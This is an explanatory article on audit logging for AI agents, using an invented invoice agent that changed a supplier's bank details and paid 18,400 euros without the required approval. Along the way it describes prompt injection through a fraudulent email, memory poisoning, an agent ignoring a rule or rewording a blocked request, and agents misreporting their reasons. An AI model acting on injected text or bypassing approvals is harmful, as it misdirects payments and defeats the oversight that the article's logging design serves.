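# Audit logging for AI agents: from recording every action to understanding what was done and why

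## What an AI agent's log contains and what it leaves out

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, which are functions that read or change things outside the model, such as a mailbox, a database or a payment system. Audit logging records those steps so that someone who wasn't watching can later find out what the agent did, on whose authority, and why. Engineers have logged ordinary software for decades, and much of their technique applies to agents. But in ordinary software the code determines the order of steps, so an engineer who finds an odd log entry can go to the line that produced it. An agent's next step depends on how the model responds to the text it has received so far, and the same request can lead to different steps on another day.

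In an invented example, a company's agent pays supplier invoices, handling 400 cases a day and leaving 60 log entries for each. At ten seconds an entry, reading one day's 24,000 entries takes about 67 hours, more than eight people can do in an eight-hour day. In one case, the agent changed a supplier's bank details and then paid 18,400 euros to the new account. Its standing instructions required it to ask a person before changing bank details. The log for that case has four tool calls, each with the status "success": read email, read invoice, update supplier, create payment. The other entries hold timings and status messages. Every entry is accurate, but the finance director cannot tell from them why the money went to that account.

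### The agent loop

The same cycle produced all four calls. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and an invoice agent would work in much the same way. Software around the model assembles a text, called the context, from the agent's instructions, descriptions of the tools and the new case. It sends the context to the model, which returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as opening a particular email. If the model requests a tool call, the software carries it out, adds the result to the context and sends the whole context back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final message, and everything from the first request to the model to that final message is one run. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single run.

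Engineers call the software around the model the harness. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, define it as all the code that executes between model calls. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, describes the harness as controlling which observations reach the model and how the model's actions take effect. Both matter for a record because the model can open a mailbox or pay someone only through the harness, and its only information about the case at hand in each call is what the harness put into the context.

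The harness can also remove information from the model's context. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes a six-phase loop that ends by checking whether the context exceeds a size threshold. If it does, the harness compacts the context by replacing older parts with a shorter summary, which can drop a user's constraints. An instruction present at the first step may therefore be missing by the thirtieth, and a log of tool calls doesn't show whether it was still in the context.

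### What each layer can record

The model provider, the harness, the tool or database, and the operating system can each keep a log, and each can record parts of the run that the others can't.

The provider's servers receive the context and generate the response, so the provider is in principle best placed to record exactly what the model received. The customer gets less. In Codex, as Bolin explains, the harness sends a list of items, and OpenAI's server builds the final prompt from them, adding a system message whose content the server controls. The model's reasoning comes back as a summary plus an encrypted block, which the harness can send back to the server but cannot read. Compaction now produces an encrypted item too, so the customer cannot read part of a compacted history. For customers who have opted into "zero data retention", OpenAI keeps a decryption key but not their data, so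 an investigator who asks OpenAI for a copy a month later should not expect one.

The harness handles the context, the model's response, the tool call and the result, so it is the natural place to log an agent's activity, but it need not record everything it handles. Microsoft tells customers who use its agent for handling incidents in the Azure cloud that they can query the agent's log to see what it did, when, and why. The log has nine event types. It includes the arguments and results of tool calls, and a separate event for a person's approval or rejection of a proposed action, which is more than many logs offer. For a model call, however, the documented fields are only names, identifiers and counts of tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. The sample values show 29,828 tokens going in and 871 coming out, so a reader can tell how long the context was but not what it contained.

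A tool or database receives only the agent's request. The invoice company's accounts system can log the old and new bank details, the time, and the login that made the change. This is good evidence that the change happened, even if the harness logged nothing. But the accounts system received a well-formed request from a valid login, and it has no record of the email or the standing rule.

The operating system can also log processes, file access and network connections. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, describes AgentSight, which places probes in the operating system's kernel and at the point where the application encrypts its network traffic. These probes monitor both the exchanges with the model and their effects on the machine. Because they run outside the agent's own software, they can pick up activity that the harness never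 logged. Wang and colleagues found that this kind of monitoring provides less information about the agent itself, so somebody has to work out which step of which run a given connection belonged to. Only a few of the systems they reviewed combine outside monitoring with logs from the agent's own software.

### Log entry, trace and audit record

A log entry is the stored record of one event, such as a tool call, a file read or an approval. An entry can be too incomplete to be of much use. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that includes a database call but not the query or the data that came back. In the paper's terms, the action is covered, but nobody can recover what happened.

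A trace is the set of entries from one run, linked by identifiers. Each of Microsoft's events has a trace ID shared across one request, a span ID for a timed operation within that request, and the ID of the parent span that started the operation. A reviewer at the invoice company can use these IDs to pull one case's 60 entries out of the day's 24,000 and put them in order. This saves most of the 67 hours if the reviewer already knows which case to look for.

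The trace records what each step did but not what the step relied on, as Nian and colleagues point out, so a reader has to infer those dependencies. For example, a parent pointer connects the payment to the operation that launched it, but doesn't connect the new account number to the email in which that number first appeared.

An audit record has a stricter purpose than a trace. It must let someone decide whether an action complied with a rule and who is responsible for it, and give them reason to believe that nobody has altered the evidence. Nian and colleagues imagine an agent that queries customer records and then sends an email. The trace includes both steps but omits that a policy check blocked the first version of the email, that the agent rewrote it, and that a person approved the second. Without those events, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent complied throughout or worked around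 a control.

They also prove that if a rule depends on a field and none of the relevant entries has that field, the verdict can only be "undecidable", never "complied" or "violated", however many entries there are. The invoice company's rule depends on an approval, so if its log has no field for approvals, the rule is undecidable for every change of bank details the agent has made. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists what a fuller entry would contain: the instruction behind the call, the chain of authorization at that moment, the inputs and outputs, the policy decision and approval status, and links to whatever the call depended on. Those links take the most resources to record and query at scale, which is probably part of the reason they are so often missing.

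Vendors use "audit log" to mean different things. Celigo's *Monitor AI agent and guardrail activity with execution logs* separates "execution logs", which record what an agent did, from "audit logs", which record what users and administrators did. Microsoft uses "audit logging" for its record of the agent's own actions and keeps changes to the underlying cloud resources in a separate activity log. If a buyer asks whether a product "has audit logs", a truthful yes could refer to either kind of record.

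### Four meanings of "why"

When the finance director asks why the agent paid the new account, the question could mean any of four things.

It could be about authority, meaning the instruction, permission or approval under which the agent acted. The agent had general permission to pay invoices, but it had permission for this change of bank details only if a person agreed to the change.

It could be about what was in the model's context when it requested the update, including whether the standing rule was there and whether the email was there in full or as a line in a summary.

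A log entry could record the stated reason, which is whatever the model wrote about its choice in its reasoning text, a reason field or a closing report. An example is "Updated bank details as requested by supplier."

Or it could be about the cause, which is anything that would have changed the action if it had been different. If removing one sentence from the email would have made the agent stop and ask a person, that sentence was a cause of the payment.

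These four can easily differ. For example, a manager might approve a change because the same fraudulent email fooled them too, so the change is properly authorized even though fraud caused it. An ordinary action log, which records times, tool names, arguments and statuses, is not a reliable source for any of the four.

A log of an agent's tool calls can omit the user's approval of its actions. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) searched three public collections of recorded agent runs and found explicit approvals in none of 6,899 runs from AgentDojo, 6 of 483 from STAC and 2 of 571 records from R-Judge. None of the three had real timestamps. Researchers built these collections to study attacks and unsafe behaviour, so the figures are weak evidence of how often companies' own logs lack approvals, and in AgentDojo the user sends one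 message at the start and has no later chance to approve anything. In a fourth collection, τ-bench, agents must get the user's confirmation before they change anything, and the user explicitly gave permission before the change in 1,039 of 1,980 runs. Those approvals are in the chat messages. None of τ-bench's 26 tools is an approval tool, so a log of tool calls alone would not have included any of the approvals.

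Kekatos and colleagues compare two banking runs that closely resemble the invoice case. Both make the same three calls: read the inbox, get past transactions, and send money. Only the contents of the calls differ. In one run, the money goes to a supplier whose account number appears in the transaction history. In the other, an attacker has planted an instruction in an email, and the money goes to an account number that appears only in that email. The invoice case is harder because a genuine change of bank details also introduces an account number that no earlier transaction contains. The company can probably fetch the original email from the mailbox, but it cannot fetch the context at the moment of the update unless the harness saved it.

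Wang and colleagues found that logging systems commonly keep inputs, outputs and timings, but fewer keep reasoning or permissions. Where the reasoning is missing, later analysis can only infer it. A stated reason is also model output and may be inaccurate. Shah and Kathrotia design their record on the assumption that the model may misreport what it read or why it acted, so the harness writes the entries rather than the model.

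A log can't record the cause of an agent's action, because a causal claim is about what would have happened if something had been different. A log can at most preserve enough of the inputs for someone to rerun the step with one thing changed. The model's output varies between runs even on the same input, so a single rerun proves little.

Shah and Kathrotia tried to measure how much harder it is to investigate a fault with only a log of tool calls. They planted faults in 120 runs, including instructions hidden in incoming text, constraints lost in compaction and old approvals that were reused. Using only the tool calls, their analysis found the step where the fault began in 20 runs (16.7 percent). With a fuller record of what entered and left the context, the agent's memory and its approvals, it found the step in 98.3 percent. The gap is real, but the test favored the fuller record because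 the same people designed that record and chose the faults, many of which involved events that a log of tool calls doesn't capture. Incidents of a kind they hadn't foreseen would be a harder test.

### Four explanations that fit the same log

For the 18,400 euros, at least four accounts agree with every entry:

- Somebody approved the change, perhaps by phone or in a chat, and no system wrote the approval to the log.
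- The email misled the agent. It may have come from a fraudster posing as the supplier, with a line claiming that the finance team had already confirmed the new account.
- The rule about asking a person had dropped out of the context by the time the agent reached the update, for instance because a summary left it out.
- The rule was in the context and the agent ignored it.

The status "success" does not distinguish between the four cases. It means that the accounts system accepted the request, which it would have done in every case, because the rule was a sentence in the agent's instructions and no software enforced it. Unenforced rules seem to be common. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of the rule files that harnesses load into the context, which found that 84 to 96 percent of the security rules had no matching control in the harness.

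Each explanation calls for a different repair. If a colleague approved the change, the company should look at how its staff verify suppliers, and the agent may have done nothing wrong. If an email misled the agent, the repair is to how the system handles incoming text. If the rule was lost from the agent's context, the repair is to the harness. If the agent had the rule and ignored it, rewording the instruction would probably help less than having the accounts system refuse such changes without a recorded approval. More than one explanation can be true. A fraudulent email could have arrived when the rule was already missing from the context, and perhaps neither fault alone would have led to the transfer.

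## Deciding which questions the record must answer

In the invoice example, the log's builders recorded what the software could easily report: which tool ran, how long it took and whether it returned an error. The finance director needed other information, which could no longer be added. Builders can avoid this by listing, before the agent starts work, who is likely to ask questions and what each person will have to decide.

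### Who will ask

At least five people or bodies could ask about the change of bank details that preceded the 18,400-euro payment.

| Who asks | What they must decide | Fields they need |
|---|---|---|
| The operator repairing the fault | Whether to change the instructions, the harness or the accounts system | The context just before the update; versions of the model, instructions and harness; tool arguments, results, errors and retries |
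| The supplier still waiting for its money | Whether to claim payment again, and from whom | Invoice number, amount, old and new account, time of the change, a person to contact |
| An internal auditor | Whether the company's control over bank details worked all year | For every change: the approval decision, the approver and their right to approve, the time, and the rule in force that day |
| A regulator, if the system is a regulated one | Whether the system stayed within its intended use | Version in service, periods of use, malfunctions, human interventions |
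| A court | Who bears the loss | The chain from the agent back to whoever gave it the task; evidence that nobody altered the entries |

The operator needs great detail about one case within hours. The auditor needs far fewer fields, but for every change of bank details in the year. If the company made 300 changes and the log has approvals for 290, the auditor has to examine the other ten, and a sample of well-documented cases won't help. The auditor also needs the accounts system's own count of changes, because the agent's log alone cannot show whether any are missing.

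A court may ask about a step three years later, when the provider has withdrawn the model and nobody can rerun it. One of the parties will probably have a reason to dispute the log. The supplier needs perhaps six fields and should not receive any other supplier's data, so the company must be able to extract one case separately from the rest.

Nian and colleagues compared 11 earlier works on testing, controlling or auditing AI systems and found that none covered everything an audit needs. The biggest gaps were in protecting the evidence and covering the whole run, including retries, approvals and handovers. Only two of the approaches had records that would reveal tampering. These gaps may exist partly because engineers usually build the log, and they can often repair a fault without a list of approvers or proof that the entries are unaltered. Nian and colleagues judged each approach by what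 its paper specified, so their comparison is weak evidence about products that companies use.

### Five questions about any action

Nian and colleagues organize an audit around five questions: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. They write an audit verdict as a list with one slot for each question, and argue that an empty slot makes the verdict incomplete or untrustworthy. They call a system auditable if it produces and preserves enough evidence to fill the slots.

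The question "what happened?" covers actions that matter to some policy, such as tool calls, database queries, approvals and handovers to other agents, but not every internal state of the model. For the invoice agent, an adequate answer would include the old and new account numbers. The current log records only "update supplier: success".

"In what context" refers to the phases of the run around the action, not the text given to the model. If the accounts system had refused the update twice before accepting a reworded request, a log with only the final success would omit the refusals. Nian and colleagues also point out that when a log contains no approval phase, it is hard to tell whether no approval took place or nobody recorded it. They suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each phase, but leave the problem open.

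To show who was responsible, the record needs a chain that runs from the component that carried out the action back to the person who started the task. The component is much easier to record than the person. In one paper's own test of a firewall for tool calls, the records identified the immediate actor and the session but not the full chain of delegation behind them. Even a complete chain would only show who passed the task to whom. It would help to answer the legal question of whether the clerk, the company or the software vendor must pay for the mistake, but wouldn't settle it.

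The trustworthiness of the evidence underlies the other four answers, since anyone able to edit the entries could have written those answers too.

None of the five questions covers why the agent acted. Nian and colleagues argue that any proposed sixth question is either already part of the five or a limit on how to collect evidence, such as privacy. They place interpretability largely under "what happened", as a matter of how fully the record preserves each action. The invoice case suggests that this isn't enough. A record could show the change of account, no retries, no approval, the clerk who assigned the case, and a valid signature on every entry. That would answer all five questions and support a verdict of violation, but the finance director still wouldn't know whether an email misled the agent or the rule had dropped out of its context.

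The five questions therefore work well for deciding whether someone broke a rule but poorly for repairing the agent, because a repair also requires the operator to have the contents of the context and enough of the inputs to rerun the step. The paper acknowledges that it offers no formal proof that five questions are enough and no complete audit of any deployed system.

### Comply, violate or undecidable

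The record may show that the agent complied with a rule, show that it violated the rule, or leave the question undecidable. The question is undecidable when the record lacks something the rule depends on, so further checking of the same record can't settle it.

Proposition 1 in *Auditable Agents* is the reason the company's rule on changes of bank details is undecidable. Applied to that rule, its argument has four steps:

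1. List the fields the rule depends on: the change, its time, the approval decision, the approver and the time of approval. Call this set F.
2. Take every entry that could bear on the rule, including any entries about approvals, and pool the fields they contain. Call this set R.
3. The rule is decidable only if every field in F is also in R, or F ⊆ R.
4. If no relevant entry contains an approval decision, then R doesn't contain one either, because pooling cannot add a field that no entry had. F is not a subset of R, and the verdict is "undecidable".

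The agent writes 24,000 entries a day, or 6 million in 250 working days. Adding one new field, filled in at every change, would help more in meeting this rule than all of those entries.

Nian and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a deep result, and the proof follows almost directly from their definition of "decidable". But it's useful in design, because anyone with a list of the company's rules and a list of the log's fields can find the undecidable rules before the agent handles any invoices.

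The definition is somewhat too strict for rules with several parts. Suppose the company allowed changes of bank details only with approval and only on working days. A change on a Sunday would break the rule with or without approval, so a log without an approval field could still prove that violation, though it could never prove compliance. A builder should therefore ask separately which fields would prove a violation and which would prove compliance.

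The approval field also needs a value when there was no approval. If the software writes an entry only when someone approves, a missing entry could mean that nobody was asked, that somebody refused, or that the logging failed. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft European standard on logging, defines an event to include an expected change that does not occur. Under that definition, "bank details changed, approval expected, none received" is an event that the log can record.

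If the log doesn't show whether a rule was followed, it may still be possible to find out by other means. The finance director can ask colleagues whether anyone approved the change, and can search chat messages and phone records. This is practical for one payment but much less so for 300, and it works only if some trace of the approval survives outside the log.

The proposition covers only rules that a program can check, such as "this tool requires prior approval". No field can show whether the agent followed a rule such as "treat unusual requests with reasonable care". A person has to judge that, so the record must preserve what they would need, which in this case is at least the full email and the supplier's history.

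### What the law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary from the German association of electrical engineers, lists three purposes the logs must serve: helping to identify risks and substantial modifications, letting the provider monitor the system after release, and letting the deployer (the organization using the system) monitor its operation.

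The article specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Providers of other systems must work out their own fields from the three purposes.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. In both cases the period must suit the system's purpose and be at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep these logs as part of the documents that financial services law already requires. Six months can be too short for an audit. If a company deletes its logs after six months and an auditor reviews the previous calendar year in January, most entries from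 the first half of that year will be gone.

These duties apply only to high-risk systems. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* lists high-risk uses including employment, education, credit scoring, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, but not paying supplier invoices. Article 12 therefore probably doesn't cover the invoice agent, although it could cover an agent the same company uses to rank job applicants.

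In July 2026, an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI used as a safety component in regulated products, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*. Systems already in service by the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly later, though Mondaq finds the position of public authorities unclear. A company that relies on this exception will want a log of every change to the model, the instructions and the tools, since it may have to show that its agent's design has not changed significantly.

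Unlike these three articles, Article 86 can require a deployer to explain a decision. It covers decisions based on AI output in most of the listed high-risk uses. Anyone seriously affected by such a decision can ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. A deployer that kept only times, tool names and statuses would have little to base that explanation on.

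Two standards are supposed to turn Article 12 into engineering requirements. According to Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, supplies the technical specification, while the European standard, prEN 18229-1, connects logging to the Act. Companies that follow the European standard can eventually gain a legal presumption of conformity.

Neither was final when Smith wrote in June 2026. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a later project page from the German standards body DIN, gives the international text a 2026 edition number but still lists the European adoption as a final draft. CEN plans to publish prEN 18229-1 on 30 May 2027, about six months before the first high-risk duties apply. Arthur Cox, a law firm, reported in its *Horizon Scanner* (2026) that the first standard to receive legal recognition under the Act covers quality management,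 not logging.

The drafts are mainly about whether a system is working properly. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft international standard, groups the triggers for logging into operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. The triggers include software errors, unusual inputs, suspected attacks, and users' requests and their outcomes. According to VDE, logs must record failed operations, retries, fallbacks and escalations, which would cover much of what Nian and colleagues mean by context.

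CEN's draft defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that the system conformed to the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The invoice agent could pass that test even if it paid a fraudster, because it was the right version and paying invoices was its intended purpose. The draft also defines harm in terms of health and fundamental rights, and counts property damage only where it can lead to one of those harms, so a misdirected payment would usually not qualify. Where a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the draft goes beyond the six-month minimum for retention and requires the logs to last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it.

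US rules in finance and health also focus on events. Since a 2022 amendment, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4, which governs how brokers keep records, has allowed them to use an electronic system with a complete, time-stamped audit trail. The trail must cover every change and deletion, including, where applicable, the individual responsible, so that someone can recreate the original record. Because it tracks the history of the record, a broker could have a complete history of an order ticket without any account of why an agent placed the order.

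The Security Rule that the US health department issued in 2003 under the HIPAA law calls for mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems containing electronic patient data, so storing the records without reviewing them isn't enough. But the rule doesn't list the fields an activity log needs or require the log to explain why a person or an agent opened a patient's file.

### When guidance asks for reasons

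International guidance from July 2026 on managing agents is not binding, but it recommends much more than these laws require. Under its auditability principle, authorized people must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions as well as its actions, both during a run and afterwards. The guidance recommends that developers log inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs and outcomes, along with reasoning traces that cover how the agent divided up its goal, which plans it rejected, and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. It also recommends an interface where users can inspect what an agent did on their behalf.

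A rejected plan could be very useful in the invoice case. If the reasoning included "ask finance to confirm the new account" followed by a reason not to, the operator would have evidence that the agent had considered approval, and could look first at why the agent went ahead without it. But a log can contain only the plans that the model wrote out, and customers may not receive all of those if the provider encrypts the reasoning, as OpenAI does for Codex.

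The request for the influence of retrieved information is harder to meet. The log can hold only the model's stated reason, which doesn't establish whether the email changed the agent's decision. A builder who follows the guidance should label the field as the model's account, so that an auditor doesn't treat it as fact.

### Why not record everything?

Nobody can foresee every question, which is a reasonable argument for recording everything instead of choosing the questions first. A new kind of fraud, for example, may well raise a question nobody had listed. The ISO/IEC draft also accepts that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running, and that the relevance of an event can change over time.

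Proposition 1 shows a weakness in this argument. In practice, "everything" means every event and field the software has been set up to capture. If a manager approves a change by phone and nobody enters the approval into a system, the log won't contain it and the rule will still be undecidable, however many tool calls, timings and status messages the company pays to store.

However, the proposition applies only to missing information, and broad recording can preserve information that nobody thought to create a field for. In τ-bench, for example, the approvals were in the chat messages, so a company that had kept the messages could recover them later. Keeping raw text therefore gives some protection against unforeseen questions, as long as the information passed through the system.

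Keeping everything has drawbacks. ISO/IEC warns that logging adds complexity and can slow a system down, and privacy law limits how long a company can keep emails and bank details. Structured fields can add little delay by comparison. Nian and colleagues tested a firewall that checks each tool call against policy before the call runs and records the decision. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call over 1,000 calls, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. They built the firewall themselves, and the figure excludes time spent waiting for human approval, but the time needed to write the extra fields seems unlikely to be a serious obstacle.

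The better policy is probably to create fields for every rule the company already has, and to keep the raw messages and contexts for as long as it can justify. The list of fields will still need revision, and CEN's draft includes a section on continually reassessing which events to log. Whenever someone asks a question the record cannot answer, the company should consider adding the missing field early, because a new field won't cover past cases. If the invoice company starts recording approvals tomorrow, it can check changes of bank details from then on, but its log still won't show whether anyone approved the change behind the 18,400-euro payment.

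## Recording actions so that each can be traced to a request and its inputs

Even with the right fields, log entries have to connect to one another. Someone investigating the 18,400-euro payment should be able to start at "create payment" and work back to the request that opened the case, the text in the agent's context at the time, and any approval. Standard tracing tools are good at linking an action to its request, but they help much less with linking it to the context or an approval.

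### Building a trace

For the invoice agent, the harness would build a trace like this:

1. A new case arrives. The harness generates a trace ID, which is a long random number, and opens a span for the whole run. This first span has no parent.
2. Before calling the model, the harness opens another span. It has the same trace ID, a span ID of its own, and the first span's ID as its parent.
3. The model requests a tool call, such as reading the email, and the request has its own call ID. The harness opens a span for the tool, stores the call ID in it, runs the tool, and closes the span with an end time and a status.
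4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the model returns its final message. The harness then closes the first span.

If the agent asks a second agent to verify the supplier, the harness opens a span for that delegation, and the second agent's spans are recorded with that span as their parent.

The model call and the tool call may both be children of the run, so neither span points to the other. In that case, only the call ID connects the model's request to what the harness did in response. Microsoft uses a call ID to pair the start of each tool call with its end, and the entry also names the sub-agent that made the call. Handoffs between agents have their own event type.

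Logging code can easily omit information needed to trace an action. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) proposes an "action audit trail", code that wraps an agent's functions and writes an entry before a function runs, after it runs and when it fails. One goal is to link each action to the request that triggered it, but the sample code doesn't store the request. Its error entries record only the action, the phase and the error text. The time and session keep their default values, so nobody could tell which run an error belonged to. The code is only a sketch, and a working version would presumably fix this, but a builder should check the entries for failed calls as carefully as those for successful ones.

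### Handing over to another agent or company

A caller that sends a request to an agent on another machine has to include the trace's identifiers, so that the agent's actions can be linked to the same trace. The web standard W3C Trace Context defines a header that carries the trace ID and the caller's span ID. The receiver keeps the trace ID and records the caller's span ID as the parent of its own span. Many agents reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), a vendor's guide, reports that shared conventions for MCP now cover passing this header, but that not every MCP implementation follows them yet.

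The chain breaks if any component in between, such as a queue that stores only message bodies, drops the header. Another company may also start a new trace for every outside request because it has little reason to trust the sender's identifiers. Investigators can still join the two records if each company logs the other's trace ID next to its own.

When a request passes between companies, each company holds only its own part of the trace. If the invoice company pays an outside firm whose agent verifies suppliers, the invoice company's log will show when the request left and what came back, but the steps in between will be in the other firm's log. The contract therefore needs to cover how long that firm keeps its entries and when it must hand them over.

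### The OpenTelemetry conventions

Trace IDs let software assemble the tree of calls, but two vendors may still give the same field different names. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for collecting traces, metrics and logs, publishes shared names called semantic conventions. In May 2026, CNCF's *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces OpenTelemetry's Graduation* (2026) marked the overall project as ready for widespread production use.

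The conventions for generative AI are less settled. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists changes to them in every version from 1.37 to 1.41, and in May 2026 their status was still "Development". In June the project moved them to their own repository, where Wang found no official release as of 21 August.

Both OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* give each field a requirement level. The main ones, in copies from before the move, are:

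| Operation | Required, recommended or expected when available | Only if the operator opts in |
|---|---|---|
| Running an agent (`invoke_agent`) | Operation name; model provider; agent name, ID and version; conversation ID; model; token counts; reason the model stopped | System instructions; input messages |
| Retrieving documents (`retrieval`) | Operation name; data source ID | Query text; documents retrieved |

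The conventions also name operations for creating an agent, calling a model and executing a tool. A separate event can hold the full chat history, inputs and outputs of a model call, but according to Wang it is opt-in too, and some programming languages don't support it yet.

Prompts and outputs are therefore missing by default. The invoice company would get the tree of calls, the name of the model and the length of each context, but not the email or the rule. This default is reasonable for ordinary monitoring, since messages often contain private data. An audit record needs the content, so its builder has to turn on content recording. Even then, the convention requires only an ID and a relevance score for a retrieved document, so the builder should check that the log also stores the text, or a pointer to a copy that won't change.

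Two details can mislead someone who searches these traces later. The software records the provider's name from the information available to it, and the name can be wrong when one company's service passes requests to another company's model. Version 1.37 also renamed the provider field, but software built for earlier versions is supposed to keep the old name until an operator changes a setting. A search for only the new name could therefore miss agents that still use the old one.

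Adding the conventions to each new framework takes substantial engineering time, according to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026). The project has been testing whether a team of agents can do much of this work, with engineers reviewing the plan and the resulting code.

### Requester, agent and approver

The fields above identify the agent but not the people behind an action. Suppose the invoice agent logs in to the accounts system as the clerk who assigned the case. The system records that the clerk changed the bank details, and an auditor cannot distinguish the agent's changes from the clerk's own. If all the company's agents share one account, the auditor can tell that an agent made the change, but not which agent, in which run or for whom.

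Stolen credentials make this worse. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (Raza, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attacker could issue commands by stealing an API key (a password that software uses) or imitating a trusted agent. If the log entry contains only an account name, the attacker's command looks the same as a legitimate one.

The remedy is to give each agent its own login and to put each party in a separate field. For the change of bank details, the fields might be:

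| Field | Value | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | Accounts payable clerk, employee 214 | The system that received the request |
| Agent | Invoice agent, version 3.2, with the trace ID of the run | The harness |
| Login used | The invoice agent's own account | The accounts system |
| Approver | None; approval expected | The approval system |
| Approved action | None; would hold the supplier and both account numbers | The approval system |

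When a run starts on a schedule, the requester field should name the schedule and the person who set it up. Recording the requester and the approver in separate fields also lets an auditor check that they were different people.

An approval needs to specify the exact action. Shah and Kathrotia cite an audit of three agent frameworks. All three controlled which tools an agent could use, but none checked the values in each call by default. Permission to "update suppliers" would therefore cover a fraudster's account as well as a genuine one.

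The record should also count how many times the agent has used each approval. An agent that retries a step, delegates it or resumes after a crash can carry out one approved action several times, even if every attempt gets a fresh single-use token. In the work that Shah and Kathrotia cite, preventing this required the system that issued the approval to keep a lasting count of its uses. If two payments share an approval ID, an auditor can see that the second had no approval of its own.

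### Order in time is not dependence

Neither parent pointers nor the order of the entries shows what a step relied on. The invoice log lists "read email" and "read invoice" before "update supplier", but the new account number could have come from the email, the invoice, or something the agent had stored months earlier.

Security researchers met this problem when they tried to trace intrusions through operating-system logs. BackTracker, which Samuel King and Peter Chen presented in 2003, logs events such as one process starting another or a process reading or writing a file. When an investigator picks a suspicious file, BackTracker finds the process that wrote it, then the files that process had read before writing it, then the processes that wrote those files, and so on. It produces a graph of everything that could have affected the suspicious file.

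This works badly for long-running programs. A mail program may read thousands of messages in a week, and the operating system can log what went in and what came out but not how the program used it, so every output appears to depend on every earlier input. Kyu Hyung Lee, Xiangyu Zhang and Dongyan Xu addressed this "dependence explosion" in 2013 with a system called BEEP. Such programs spend most of their time in a loop that handles one request after another, so BEEP treats each pass through the loop as a separate unit and connects two units only when data moves between them through memory. An attachment saved from one message then no longer appears to depend on all the others.

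A model's context is much like the mail program. By the thirtieth call, it may contain the company's rules, a long email thread, the invoice and twenty tool results. A log that lists all of this as input to the next action is correct, because any of it could have affected that action, but it doesn't help the finance director decide which inputs to check first.

BEEP's solution doesn't carry over to agents. An agent also runs in a loop, but the harness sends the accumulated context back to the model on each pass, so one pass shares nearly all its data with the next. An investigator also can't follow data through a model the way BEEP follows it through memory. Software can trace an account number fairly easily by searching the earlier text for the same digits, but a sentence such as "finance has already confirmed this" may change what the model does without any of its words appearing in the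 output.

Agents are easier to investigate than a mail program in one respect, though. The harness assembles the text for each call and can save all of it. If the rule about bank details isn't in the saved text, the model didn't receive it at that step.

Even this has an exception, because a model server can save time by keeping the results of processing earlier text, known as the KV cache. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of seven families of open-weight models in which the harness abandoned a step and removed its text from the request, but the server still held the cached results. Those results changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases. Shah and Kathrotia expect this mainly where a server keeps a session's state after an abandoned step.

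### Recording what moves in and out of the context

Shah and Kathrotia propose writing a record whenever a tool runs and whenever the harness moves content. Content can move between the context, the run's history, memory that lasts between runs, and outside systems such as a mailbox. The harness gives each piece of content an ID, and each record lists the IDs of the inputs and outputs. An investigator can follow these IDs backward from an action such as a payment. The links show how a piece of text reached the context, but they don't prove that it influenced the model.

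Their design covers eight kinds of transfer. Five of them would need these records in the invoice case:

| Transfer | What the harness records | Invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Content enters the context | Source, how far to trust it, how sensitive it is, the tool call that returned it | The email, with a label marking it as outside text |
| Compaction | Identifiers and user constraints before and after; a pointer to the full text | Whether the summary still contains the rule |
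| Writing to memory | The source content, its authority, who wrote it | "New account confirmed", with the email as its source |
| Delegation | The task, its inputs, the permissions passed on, the result | The request to verify the supplier |
| Rollback to an earlier state | The saved state of each store, the server's cache ID, effects that nobody can undo | A payment that has already left the bank |

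The other three are loading rules and memories into the context, merging stored memories, and actions.

The authority label matters because an agent may later treat a stored claim as fact. If the agent stores "new account confirmed" without its source, it may rely on that claim in a run three months later as if the finance team had written it. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test of 49 combinations of memory system and model. In 48, merging memories kept a claim but dropped the limits its source had placed on its use. When the researchers stored an authority label with each memory, the resulting unauthorized actions stopped.

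Trust labels also cause a form of dependence explosion. If a summary takes the lowest trust level of anything it covers, one outside email makes the whole summary untrusted, and the warning loses most of its value. A harness can reduce this problem by summarizing trusted and untrusted text separately, or by replacing old tool results with placeholders so that no summary mixes the two.

The harness has to label the source of each input itself, because text that an agent reads can include false claims about where it came from. Shah and Kathrotia describe how one planted line defeated a simple source check in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. Linking each result to the tool call that the harness had issued fixed this weakness.

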